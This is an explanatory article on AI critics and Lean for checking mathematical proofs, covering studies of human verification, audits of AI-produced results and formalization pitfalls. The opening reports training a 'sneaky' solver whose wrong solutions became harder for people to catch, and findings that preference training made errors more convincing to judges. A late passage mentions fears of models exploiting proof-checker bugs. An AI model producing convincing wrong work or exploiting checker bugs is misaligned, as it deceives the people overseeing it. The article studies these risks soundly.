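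When the researchers rewarded a solver only for right answers, it became more accurate, but its solutions became harder to judge. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and its later text was largely unintelligible. The contractors checking its solutions became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then trained the solver together with a much smaller model, the *verifier*, which scored how convincing each solution was:

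1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The solver received one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for incorrect ones that did.
3. The next verifier trained on the solutions from both roles, and the process repeated.

Over several rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these as well as they had judged the untrained solver's work, although the solver now got many more problems right. But making its solutions easy to check left it less accurate than the solver trained only for right answers.

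The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch in a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors, working under a one-minute limit, judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

Zhu and colleagues found a related effect in *preference training*, which adjusts a model towards whichever of two responses a judge prefers. They looked at wrong arithmetic answers that had fooled model judges who hadn't seen the reasoning. When the judges saw the reasoning, they caught 71.7% of these errors before preference training and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the reasoning more fluent, which removed cues to errors.

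Both results suggest that rewarding a model for convincing a judge can also make its errors more convincing. Neither shows this directly for human approval, because Kirchner and colleagues' solver learned to convince a model, and Zhu and colleagues used models to measure the effect. A critic could likewise learn to write persuasive objections to correct steps if developers reward critiques that readers like.

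### What the study of code critiques measured

In a study of computer code, McAleese and colleagues counted the real bugs caught and the problems invented by people, critics and teams of the two, a comparison that these mathematical studies lack. The teams caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and invented fewer problems. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", and most of that data was not code.

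For mathematics, we lack figures on how many more real errors people catch with a critic and how many correct steps they reject because of it. Without both figures, higher accuracy could simply mean that people became more suspicious, which helps in a test where many solutions are flawed.

### How a critic can make a reader worse

**Deferring to a false objection** *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and people recruited online through Prolific on tutoring decisions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made more wrong decisions than people given no suggestion. When shown only the AI's label, tutors were wrong in 66.0% of these cases and Prolific participants in 75.5%. Expertise reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect.

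A mathematician can test an objection to a proof in a way that a tutor often can't test an objection to a tutoring decision. But a plausible objection to a proof may still be hard to dismiss when it concerns a convention. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared grades from OpenAI's o3-mini with those of teaching assistants on 30 student submissions to a five-part proof problem. On the last part, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of 93% of the solutions, but the model agreed with each group on only 33%.

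The model had often found a real mistake but judged it too harshly. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. An assistant who deferred to it would have penalized acceptable proofs, although the study didn't test whether assistants would defer.

**Stopping after the first flagged step.** A reader who has dealt with one objection may think the checking is done. In the earlier proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter, step 5 has an easily fixed sign error and step 9 has the fatal gap. If a critic reports only the first error, a reader could fix the sign and accept the proof.

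**Taking silence for approval.** Suppose a reader working alone catches 80% of flawed solutions. A critic correctly objects to 70% of them, and the reader accepts 90% of its correct objections. If the reader checks the remaining solutions as carefully as before, the share caught is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87, or 87%.

If the reader instead approves everything the critic passes, the share falls to 63%, which is worse than working alone. To do as well as before, the reader must catch about 57% of the flawed solutions that the critic misses. That may be difficult, because errors that a critic misses are probably harder for people to see too.

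None of the mathematical studies above measures how often readers stop checking early or assume the work is correct because the critic flagged no errors. Both could cancel much of the benefit of a good critic.

### Presenting a critique

The best evidence on presentation comes from an experiment that did not use a critic. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned undergraduates to one of four displays of solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student judged ten solutions with no time limit and named the wrong step in any they rejected. The analysis covered 125 students.

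| Display | Right verdict | Wrong step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram linking the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who rejected everything would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any group. The verdicts are therefore little help in judging how often students rejected correct solutions. The results in the second column are more convincing because students had to find the error. The three new displays also put the problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the solution, so we can't tell from this experiment which feature helped.

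Zhu and colleagues tried rewriting solutions as numbered steps, in a more formal style, or in simpler language. None of these reliably helped their model judges, and all three made arithmetic solutions harder to judge. Language models don't tire of dense text as people do, so Zhou and colleagues' results are a better guide to layout for human readers. Rewriting helped when it compared a solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which gave the judges new information as well as a different style.

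A critique can do the same by quoting the exact line and giving something the reader can check. Compare two objections to the same step:

> The divisibility argument in step 4 is not rigorous.

> Step 4, "Since 12 divides *n*², 12 divides *n*," is false for *n* = 6, because 12 divides 36 but not 6.

A reader can quickly confirm the second objection, as they can the counterexample in the cosine problem. If the critic is mistaken, the reader will find out as soon as they try the counterexample. This advice makes sense, but these experiments did not test it on human readers.

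Critiques of sound work should be short. Mahinpei and colleagues asked 13 other teaching assistants to rank anonymous feedback on the student proofs. The assistants liked the model's feedback on major errors but found it too wordy when a proof was largely correct. Where neither human grader had left feedback, they preferred writing their own to using the model's in 60 of 112 rankings. These preferences don't show which feedback led to better judgments.

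A reader also needs to know whether the critic has interpreted the step correctly. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and returns feedback in ordinary language. Clicking on a step shows how the system interpreted it, with verified claims in green and unverified ones in yellow. If the interpretation is wrong, the student can discount the objection. In a study run alongside a university course, 23 students used the feedback to revise their proofs.

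The timing of a critique may also matter. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), a semester-long randomized experiment, teaching assistants saw an AI's draft feedback only after they had finished grading. The draft therefore couldn't influence the grade, so the experiment can't show whether it would have improved the grade. A compromise is to record the reader's verdict before showing the critique, then allow a revision.

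### A trial that would settle the question

The readers should be people who check proofs as part of their work, such as graduate students and mathematicians. They would judge recent model-written proofs, about half of which contain naturally occurring errors. Several experts would first agree on the errors in each proof and the reasons for them, without seeing the critic's output.

The trial would randomly assign each reading to one of four conditions:

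1. The reader works alone.
2. The reader works alone but gets as much extra time as people normally spend on a critique.
3. The reader sees only the number of the step that the critic flagged, or "no error".
4. The reader sees the full critique.

Each proof would appear in every condition, but no reader would see the same proof twice. The researchers would also score the critic's verdicts without any human reader. If readers do better in the fourth condition than in the third, the explanation itself helps, and a model that only scores steps can't fully replace a critic. If readers with critiques do no better than the critic alone, they add nothing to its verdicts.

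The main results would be how often readers reject flawed proofs for a correct reason and how often they accept sound ones. Reporting these separately for cases where the critic was right, wrong or silent would show whether readers defer to it or trust it when they shouldn't. Readers should also list every error they find, to show whether they stop after the first.

The trial would need about 350 readings of flawed proofs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of flawed proofs caught. With as many readings of sound proofs, the total across the four conditions would be 2,800. The trial would need somewhat more because readings by the same person, or of the same proof, aren't independent. This is large but realistic, since Dekoninck and colleagues' 13 judges graded more than 5,000 proofs in four weeks.

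## Checking research papers and AI-written proofs in practice

Mathematicians already use critics on published papers, their own drafts and AI-written proofs, without waiting for such a trial. Several have reported the results. These reports show what critics can find in work that mathematicians care about, but few give the number of missed errors or false alarms.

### Errors in published papers

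Early results were poor. SPOT, a benchmark from May 2025, tested whether models could find known errors in published papers. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, so only about one in 16 of its reports matched a known error. The other models scored near zero, and over eight runs models rarely found the same error twice. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because a real error missing from the benchmark's list would count as a false report.

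By late 2026 critics were finding false theorems in the mathematical literature. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a study he co-wrote for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post work before peer review, and search for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and classified by severity.

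| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

In an edge case, a theorem about all whole numbers might fail only at zero, which the author never meant to include. Nearly two-thirds of the earlier papers had a problem at least this serious, so the figure of about 6% depends heavily on where the study drew the line between minor and major problems.

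The percentages imply 39 papers with major errors in the earlier group and two in the later one. With only two cases, the true rate for the later papers could plausibly be from 0.2% to 5.2%. The rise in the share of papers with no counterexample, from 234 of 656 to 83 of 137, is much too large to be due to chance.

Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him they now do this before posting a draft. He also suggests that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that a model may find it harder to spot errors in an AI-generated argument. Over a quarter of arXiv papers began acknowledging AI use during those two months.

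The newer papers are more reliable if authors are fixing their errors, but they may be no better than the old ones if the checker is overlooking errors in text like its own. Comparing papers that disclose AI writing with papers that disclose only an AI check would help distinguish between these explanations, especially if experts and a different model also read a sample.

Searching for counterexamples also misses broken proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexample. But a mathematician can check any counterexample the search does find without trusting the model.

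In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. Some of the AI's findings were counterexamples to stated theorems.

One of the five was a 2023 paper he had co-authored. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain kernels incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Since an expert had found the error independently, the agreement is good evidence that the model understood this proof. A search for counterexamples would probably have missed the error because the theorem seems to be true.

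All five flags were correct, but with so few, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be as low as 48%. Castillo-Ramirez also points out that he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers it passed.

### A false alarm about a correct proof

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a collection of results on long-standing open problems produced by an unreleased model. Two days later, *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reported an error in one of the proofs.

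The proof concerns a game in which two players answer a referee's questions without communicating, although they may share a quantum state. It claims that if the players can't be sure of winning one round, their chance of winning *n* rounds played together falls exponentially with *n*. One lemma selects a small set of rounds such that, if the players win all of those, they win the remaining rounds with average probability at least 1 − δ. It builds the set as follows:

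1. Start with no rounds selected.
2. If the average chance of *losing* a remaining round is above δ, at least one round must have a losing chance above δ. Add that round to the set.
3. Repeat until the average is δ or less.

Each addition multiplies the chance of winning every selected round by less than 1 − δ. That chance can't fall below the chance of winning all *n* rounds, so the procedure has to stop.

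The Sienickis objected that the printed test in the second step used the average chance of *winning*. They gave a counterexample with δ = 0.1 in which the players win both of two rounds with probability 0.95 and otherwise lose both. The average chance of winning is above 0.1, so under the test the process continues. But each round has a losing chance of only 0.05, so there is no round to add. They concluded that the lemma was true but its proof was wrong, and that replacing winning with losing in the test would repair the proof.

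The objection was mistaken. OpenAI's formula had an overbar, which turns "winning" into "losing", but software dropped the bar when it extracted the text from the PDF. The Sienickis withdrew the objection in a later version and explained the error.

The objection in this false alarm looked convincing because it named the exact line and gave a counterexample that was correct for the formula it quoted. A reader who checked only the counterexample would have believed it. Critics often work from extracted text, so anyone examining an objection should first compare the quoted formula with the original page.

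### The human audit of the August results

The later, September version of the Sienickis' article audits the ten results more broadly. It covers every chapter and draws on 23 documents, 18 of which assess particular chapters. The audit found no substantive error in the main results that held up under further examination.

The Sienickis caution that the assessments vary in depth and that the 18 documents don't represent 18 independent reviewers. Some difficult arguments remain only partly checked, and they consider Chapter 8 the clearest priority for more work. They also organized the project and contributed reviews, so they aren't independent of the evidence they summarize. They used generative AI to help write and check the article.

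Later research provides a different kind of check, because someone who builds on an argument usually has to work through it. Other mathematicians have reused the mechanism in Chapter 3 and proved a stronger theorem than the one in Chapter 7, though the Sienickis note that a stronger theorem implies the original only if the assumptions match. They give less weight to entries in reference works, which show that people have recognized a result but not that anyone has verified it.

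A correct proof can also be less original than claimed. Scientific American reported that Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, and some of his colleagues found one of the August results less novel than it first appeared. Its key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. A critic that checks only for wrong steps wouldn't flag this problem, since every step could be valid.

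### Withdrawals from the October release

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, far too many for this kind of audit. The company withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on.

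Together with the 14 repairs that Leech and colleagues counted by 10 October, the withdrawals amount to about 2.4% of the manuscripts. This figure covers only errors found and reported within four days, so it gives little indication of how many there are in total. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". More than half of the results were unformalized, meaning they had no complete Lean proof.

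The withdrawals also show how an error can spread between papers. One major result in the release is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be 0.95³, or about 86%.

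A critic that checks one paper at a time would normally assume that the results that paper cites are true. For a release like this one, someone also needs a list of which papers depend on which. Checking the most heavily used papers first would find the errors that affect the most other papers.

### An author's account of his own checks

Authors can help by stating exactly what they have checked, as Liu (2026) does in unusual detail in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*. The walk repeatedly chooses two of *n* coordinates at random and rotates them by a random angle. Liu claims that it needs a number of steps proportional to *n*² to become well mixed, which removes a factor of log *n* from the best earlier upper bound.

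Liu developed the proof with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, in about three days. Repairs and auditing took another day. Some AI agents worked on parts of the proof while others tried to refute it, and Liu removed several claims that were too strong after the agents found counterexamples. Where possible, the agents also recalculated the finite algebraic parts exactly. A collaborator then ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5.

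Liu checked the theorem's statement, the proof's overall structure, its main reductions and how they depend on one another. He had not finished a line-by-line check of several technical derivations, so he calls the paper a preliminary proof report. He treated agreement among AI agents as "evidence for further checking, not as a proof by itself".

The earlier evidence that repeated passes make the same mistakes supports Liu's caution. The audits with Claude probably added more than further audits with GPT-5.6 Sol would have, but Liu doesn't report how many objections each audit raised or how many were right. His account is still useful because it points human readers to the long local derivations, which nobody has fully checked.

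### Missing denominators

A list of successful proofs doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Willison (2026) noticed that in the August release, OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems, but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

In October, OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The released results cover 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 (roughly 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted) and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

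Even with this figure, we can't tell much about how well anyone checked the proofs. The other 3,600 or so attempts could have ended without a proof, or with one that a critic rejected. If critics rejected many proofs, we would also need to know how many of those were correct. Only ten results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so an outside reader can't work this out for the rest.

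A fixed list of problems avoids some of these difficulties. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems from the 652 listed on a website of Paul Erdős's problems. They gave five AI systems the same problems with a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). They also cite Terence Tao's point that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Researchers could test critics the same way by choosing the papers in advance and reporting on all of them, including those in which the critic flagged nothing.

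### Unreported false alarms

Several researchers have used automated checkers to estimate how common errors are in the literature. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) analysed more than 37,000 mathematics papers, and *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI research. People can't confirm every error the checkers flag at this scale, so the estimates depend on how often the checkers are wrong.

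The total can look reasonable even when most of the flags are false. Suppose 4% of papers contain a major error, and a checker finds half of these but also wrongly flags 3% of the sound papers. Out of 10,000 papers, it flags

400 × 0.5 + 9,600 × 0.03 = 200 + 288 = 488.

The reported error rate is 4.9%, close to the true 4%, but 59% of the flagged papers are sound. Publishing the flagged titles would falsely accuse 288 sound papers of containing errors.

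Experts should therefore check a random sample of the flags to estimate what share are real errors. They should also read a random sample of the papers that the checker passed, which takes much longer but is the only way to estimate how many errors it missed. Castillo-Ramirez ends his article by asking other mathematicians how many papers they have checked, how many flags they got and how many were real. Collecting their answers would be a good start, although people with striking results may be more likely to reply.

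### Who does the checking

Checking the October release would take a lot of work from people who didn't ask for it. Henry Wilton, a mathematician who cares about more than a dozen of the problems, expects checking those proofs alone to take months. He contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, and found at a glance that the quality of the write-ups varied wildly.

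Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computation. If an expert needed two weeks to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 28 years. OpenAI says it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes to help people understand major AI-produced results. It also committed to improving the citations and exposition in future releases, which would save readers some time.

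Critics could shift some of this work back to authors. Gehrunger recommends that authors run an AI check on manuscripts before posting them, and on their older papers too. Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals offer a check when authors submit a paper and have referees examine any concrete objections. He points out that a mathematician can confirm in minutes that a lemma fails for *n* = 2, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

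The saving depends on the objections being as specific as that one. If journals pass on every flag, authors and referees will have to deal with the false ones. A journal could limit this by forwarding only objections that name a line and give a counterexample or a missing condition, but it would then miss some real errors, particularly gaps in proofs of true theorems.

Castillo-Ramirez would also like each paper to have a public record showing which errors people have reported, whether anyone has confirmed them, and whether the authors have fixed them. Experts often know about a mistake that no journal has corrected. The record should also keep withdrawn objections, as the Sienickis did with theirs, so that the next reader whose software drops the overbar doesn't raise the same objection.

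### Objections from mathematicians

Some mathematicians object to the releases for reasons largely unrelated to errors. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents*, the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association says OpenAI consulted an advisory group but ignored its main point, that companies shouldn't test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

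OpenAI says it used the group's advice when deciding how to release the results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's mathematical advisers describing the publication as "the beginning, not the completion" of the process.

Wilton criticizes OpenAI for naming no authors and not submitting the papers to journals, which he thinks makes it impossible for mathematicians to digest the results. He also wants companies to disclose how they select problems and how often their models fail. The figure of 4,000 attempts addresses how often the models fail, but not how the problems were selected.

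Others welcome the results but share some of these concerns. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says the association doesn't speak for all mathematicians. He compares its complaint that nobody asked for the work to Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested his identities. But he wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, and to keep human understanding at the centre of the subject.

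Some mathematicians object to using AI critics at all. One commenter on Gehrunger's article wrote that mathematicians should stop using these companies' models altogether, because of the harm the companies do to society, the environment and the mathematical community. Another mathematician agreed. A journal that made an AI check compulsory would have to decide what to do about authors and referees who refuse to take part.

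## When to use a formal proof checker instead

None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew in October came with a Lean proof. A sign error that breaks an argument should also stop a formal version of it from compiling, so a proof checker can give stronger assurance than any critic. But Lean checks only the formal proof, and someone still has to confirm that it means the same as the proof people read.

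### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a *statement*, which sets out the claim, and a *proof term*, which Lean can compare with the statement mechanically. This is a complete example:

```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) :
    ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement that for every natural number *n*, some *k* satisfies *n* + *n* = 2*k*. The third line is the proof term. It gives *n* as the value of *k*, then proves *n* + *n* = 2*n* by swapping the two sides of the library theorem 2*n* = *n* + *n*.

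A small program called the *kernel* puts *n* in place of *k* and confirms that the library theorem proves exactly the resulting equation. If the third line used *n* + 1 instead, the theorem would have to prove *n* + *n* = 2(*n* + 1), and Lean would reject the proof.

For longer proofs, people and models write *tactics*, commands that build the proof term. A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the finished term no matter what produced it. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares this to trusting an operating system but not its applications.

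Every proof also depends on *axioms*, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most formal mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, including a form of the axiom of choice. An author can add more, and a proof will compile even if the author has added its conclusion as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so this takes seconds to check. The list also shows whether the author left a gap with the placeholder `sorry`.

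### A statement that compiles but says the wrong thing

The next theorem also compiles:

```lean
theorem another_solution :
    ∃ n : Nat, n ≠ 5 ∧ n - 5 = 0 :=
  ⟨3, by decide⟩
```

The statement that some natural number other than 5 solves *n* − 5 = 0 is false in ordinary arithmetic but provable in Lean. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, and the natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 = 0. Division has a similar convention, *x*/0 = 0, which makes it possible to prove that 1/*x* = 0 has a solution.

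Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives another example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. The formal statement says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

The second mistake, the false version of Fermat's theorem, is easier to discover because anyone who tries to prove it will fail and eventually recheck the statement. The equation with the extra solution already has a proof, so a reader who hears only that Lean checked it gets no warning of the mistake.

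### Faithful formalization

A *faithful formalization* is a formal statement that means the same thing as the informal one it represents. The kernel can't test faithfulness because its input doesn't include the informal statement. This is the main weakness of formal checking, and it gets worse as the mathematics becomes more specialized.

An expert can judge the Fermat example by reading two lines. Other statements depend on definitions that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, doesn't yet contain. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. To judge such a statement, someone also has to read the new definitions.

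The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, is a larger case. The company Axiom has formalized its proof. The definitions that matter for the statement take up about 5,600 lines of code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the unusual groups on the list. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If someone had defined one of the listed groups wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. This argument is weaker for mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, like the one about subtraction.

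The Lean code that comes with a paper sometimes doesn't attempt the main theorem. Leech and colleagues estimate that about 42% of OpenAI's October results have complete Lean proofs, and Xena reports that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. If each theorem belongs to a different paper, at most 252 of the 722 papers (about 35%) have a formal proof of their main result.

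One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, a substantial but narrower result. It would be a mistake to count the whole paper as "verified in Lean", and OpenAI never claimed that the code covered all of it.

### A correct formal proof of a wrong argument

Even when the statement is faithful, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a short example. The theorem says that

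*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 for every *x* ≥ −1.

In one test, ChatGPT was given a false proof based on the factorization *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked to write that argument in Lean. It used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), instead and produced a proof that compiled. Lean verified the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

A good critic would handle this case better because it could point out that *p*(0) = 1, while the claimed factorization gives −1 at *x* = 0. A student told only that the Lean proof compiled would keep the wrong factorization.

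In research, too, a formal proof can differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September OpenAI released a proof, with Lean code, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Lemma 8.6 of the written paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order *m* using the derivatives of the input up to order *m* + 4. The closest result in the Lean code needs derivatives of the input up to order *m* + 5, because its proof sums a different series. The two versions also differ in an estimate for the pressure and in how they prove it.

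Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The theorem doesn't depend on the stronger bound, because the formal proof uses the weaker one. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger bound elsewhere is relying on something that Lean hasn't checked.

They also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop, a problem no program can solve in every case. The difficulty comes from resolving ambiguities. This result covers every possible text, so it doesn't show how often models mistranslate ordinary papers. An error rate on a random sample of papers would be more useful to someone deciding how far to trust a translation.

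### Lean and critics compared

| | Lean | A critic |
|---|---|---|
| What acceptance guarantees | The formal statement follows from the listed axioms | Nothing, although a critic with a low miss rate provides evidence |
| What a failure tells you | This code doesn't prove this statement | Which step the critic thinks is wrong, and why |
| Cost | From one short session for a lemma to days of work by many agents | Often less than a dollar for an olympiad proof |
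| Coverage | Mathematics with formal definitions | Any written argument |
| What a reader learns | Which assumptions and earlier results the formal proof uses | A reason or counterexample, which may be mistaken |

The second row causes the most confusion. *Human skepticism and formal verification*, an article by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman for Proofs and Prompts, includes a screenshot of an unfinished Lean proof that √2 is irrational, with one line marked as an error. The line is meant to show that a fraction's numerator and denominator share no factor. This is true because Lean stores fractions in lowest terms, so the fault must be in the code. The audits of LeanPRM's training labels found many more failures of this kind.

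A disproof is much more informative than a failed compilation, which can result from bad syntax alone. If Lean accepts a counterexample, the formal statement is false, though the original claim may still be true if it was translated incorrectly.

### What formalization costs now

Formalizing a major theorem used to take years. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic's models formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

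Individual mathematicians can now formalize their own work too. Taylor (2026) says anyone with a subscription to a frontier model can verify their own results by following the instructions in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Papers in fields that Mathlib covers well should be the easiest to formalize. The library already contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

Checking someone else's formal proof can still require a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, because Lean is a programming language and unknown code could delete files.

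These figures leave out the time experts spend reading definitions. Models have made it far less expensive to write a proof, but not to confirm that it proves the right thing, so confirmation now probably accounts for a larger share of the total cost.

### Formal Papers

Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, the largest test of formal checking on existing research, began in early December. It is a collection of mathematics and computer science papers that AI has translated into Lean. According to the project's website, the kernel has checked all the code and none of it contains `sorry`, but the faithfulness of the statements is experimental and needs human verification.

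Counts of the papers differ. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a Czech news item by miho, gives 25,031, while Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* cites an outside survey that found 27,939. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) reports that 1,109 entries include a "refuted key result". That is about 4% of the collection on either count. About 75% have notes on smaller discrepancies, such as differences in wording.

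According to the repository, a mismatch is not necessarily an error in the paper, because the AI may have mistranslated the claim, overlooked an unstated assumption or used an old version. The 4% is therefore not an error rate for mathematics. The entries are also labelled "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", meaning an AI agent reviewed the work and nobody has yet asked the authors about it.

The individual cases vary a great deal:

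- **A missing condition.** A paper on Bayesian learning assumes that a loss function reaches its minimum. The AI gave a function that gets ever closer to 0 without reaching it, as *e*⁻ˣ does. Several theorems in the paper depend on the assumption, and adding a condition repairs them.
- **A false limit in a published paper.** A 2025 article in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* claims that certain averages approach 1. In the AI's counterexample, their real part stays at ½. The published version contains the disputed claim. The AI repaired this one but raised other problems that it couldn't fix.
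- **An extension that adds nothing.** A 2026 conference paper adds a rule to a proof system and claims that the result is more powerful. The AI objects that the new rule already follows from the old ones. It disputes three claims and offers no repair.

The first case resembles the Fermat example, since the author may have regarded the condition as obvious. The third would be serious if the formal definitions match the paper's. Someone who knows the field could probably settle each case fairly quickly by comparing a few definitions with those in the original, because Lean has already checked the logic.

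As with other automated checks of the literature, experts would have to sample both flagged and unflagged papers, because a mistranslation can hide a real error or introduce one that isn't in the paper. If they examined 100 of the 1,109 flagged entries and confirmed 60 as real errors, the number of real errors among all 1,109 would probably be between about 550 and 770.

A successful entry may also prove less than it seems to. When a proof needs a known theorem that nobody has formalized, the project adds that theorem as an axiom, called a *megatheorem*. The proof then depends on the megatheorem being true and correctly stated. This is reasonable, since mathematicians also cite results without reproving them, and the project records which megatheorems each paper uses.

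### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November is 17 million lines of Lean, so people have to rely on proof checkers. Fortunately, the statement is short. Mathlib's version is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes the point 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign one.

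A number theorist can compare these few lines with a textbook, then check that the archive contains a proof of the same statement. The definitions come from a library that many people have read and used, so faithfulness is much less of a concern here than for the classification of finite simple groups.

Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and exposed several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen a model try this without being asked.

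One protection against a bug in a proof checker is to export the proof and run it through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share the bug. Lean's developers maintain a public comparison of 36 checkers. Breitner created `con-leche`, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Mathematicians turned to it when the Riemann proof appeared.

These precautions make a kernel bug an unlikely cause of a wrong result. For most AI-written Lean code, a mistaken or incomplete statement is a more likely cause.

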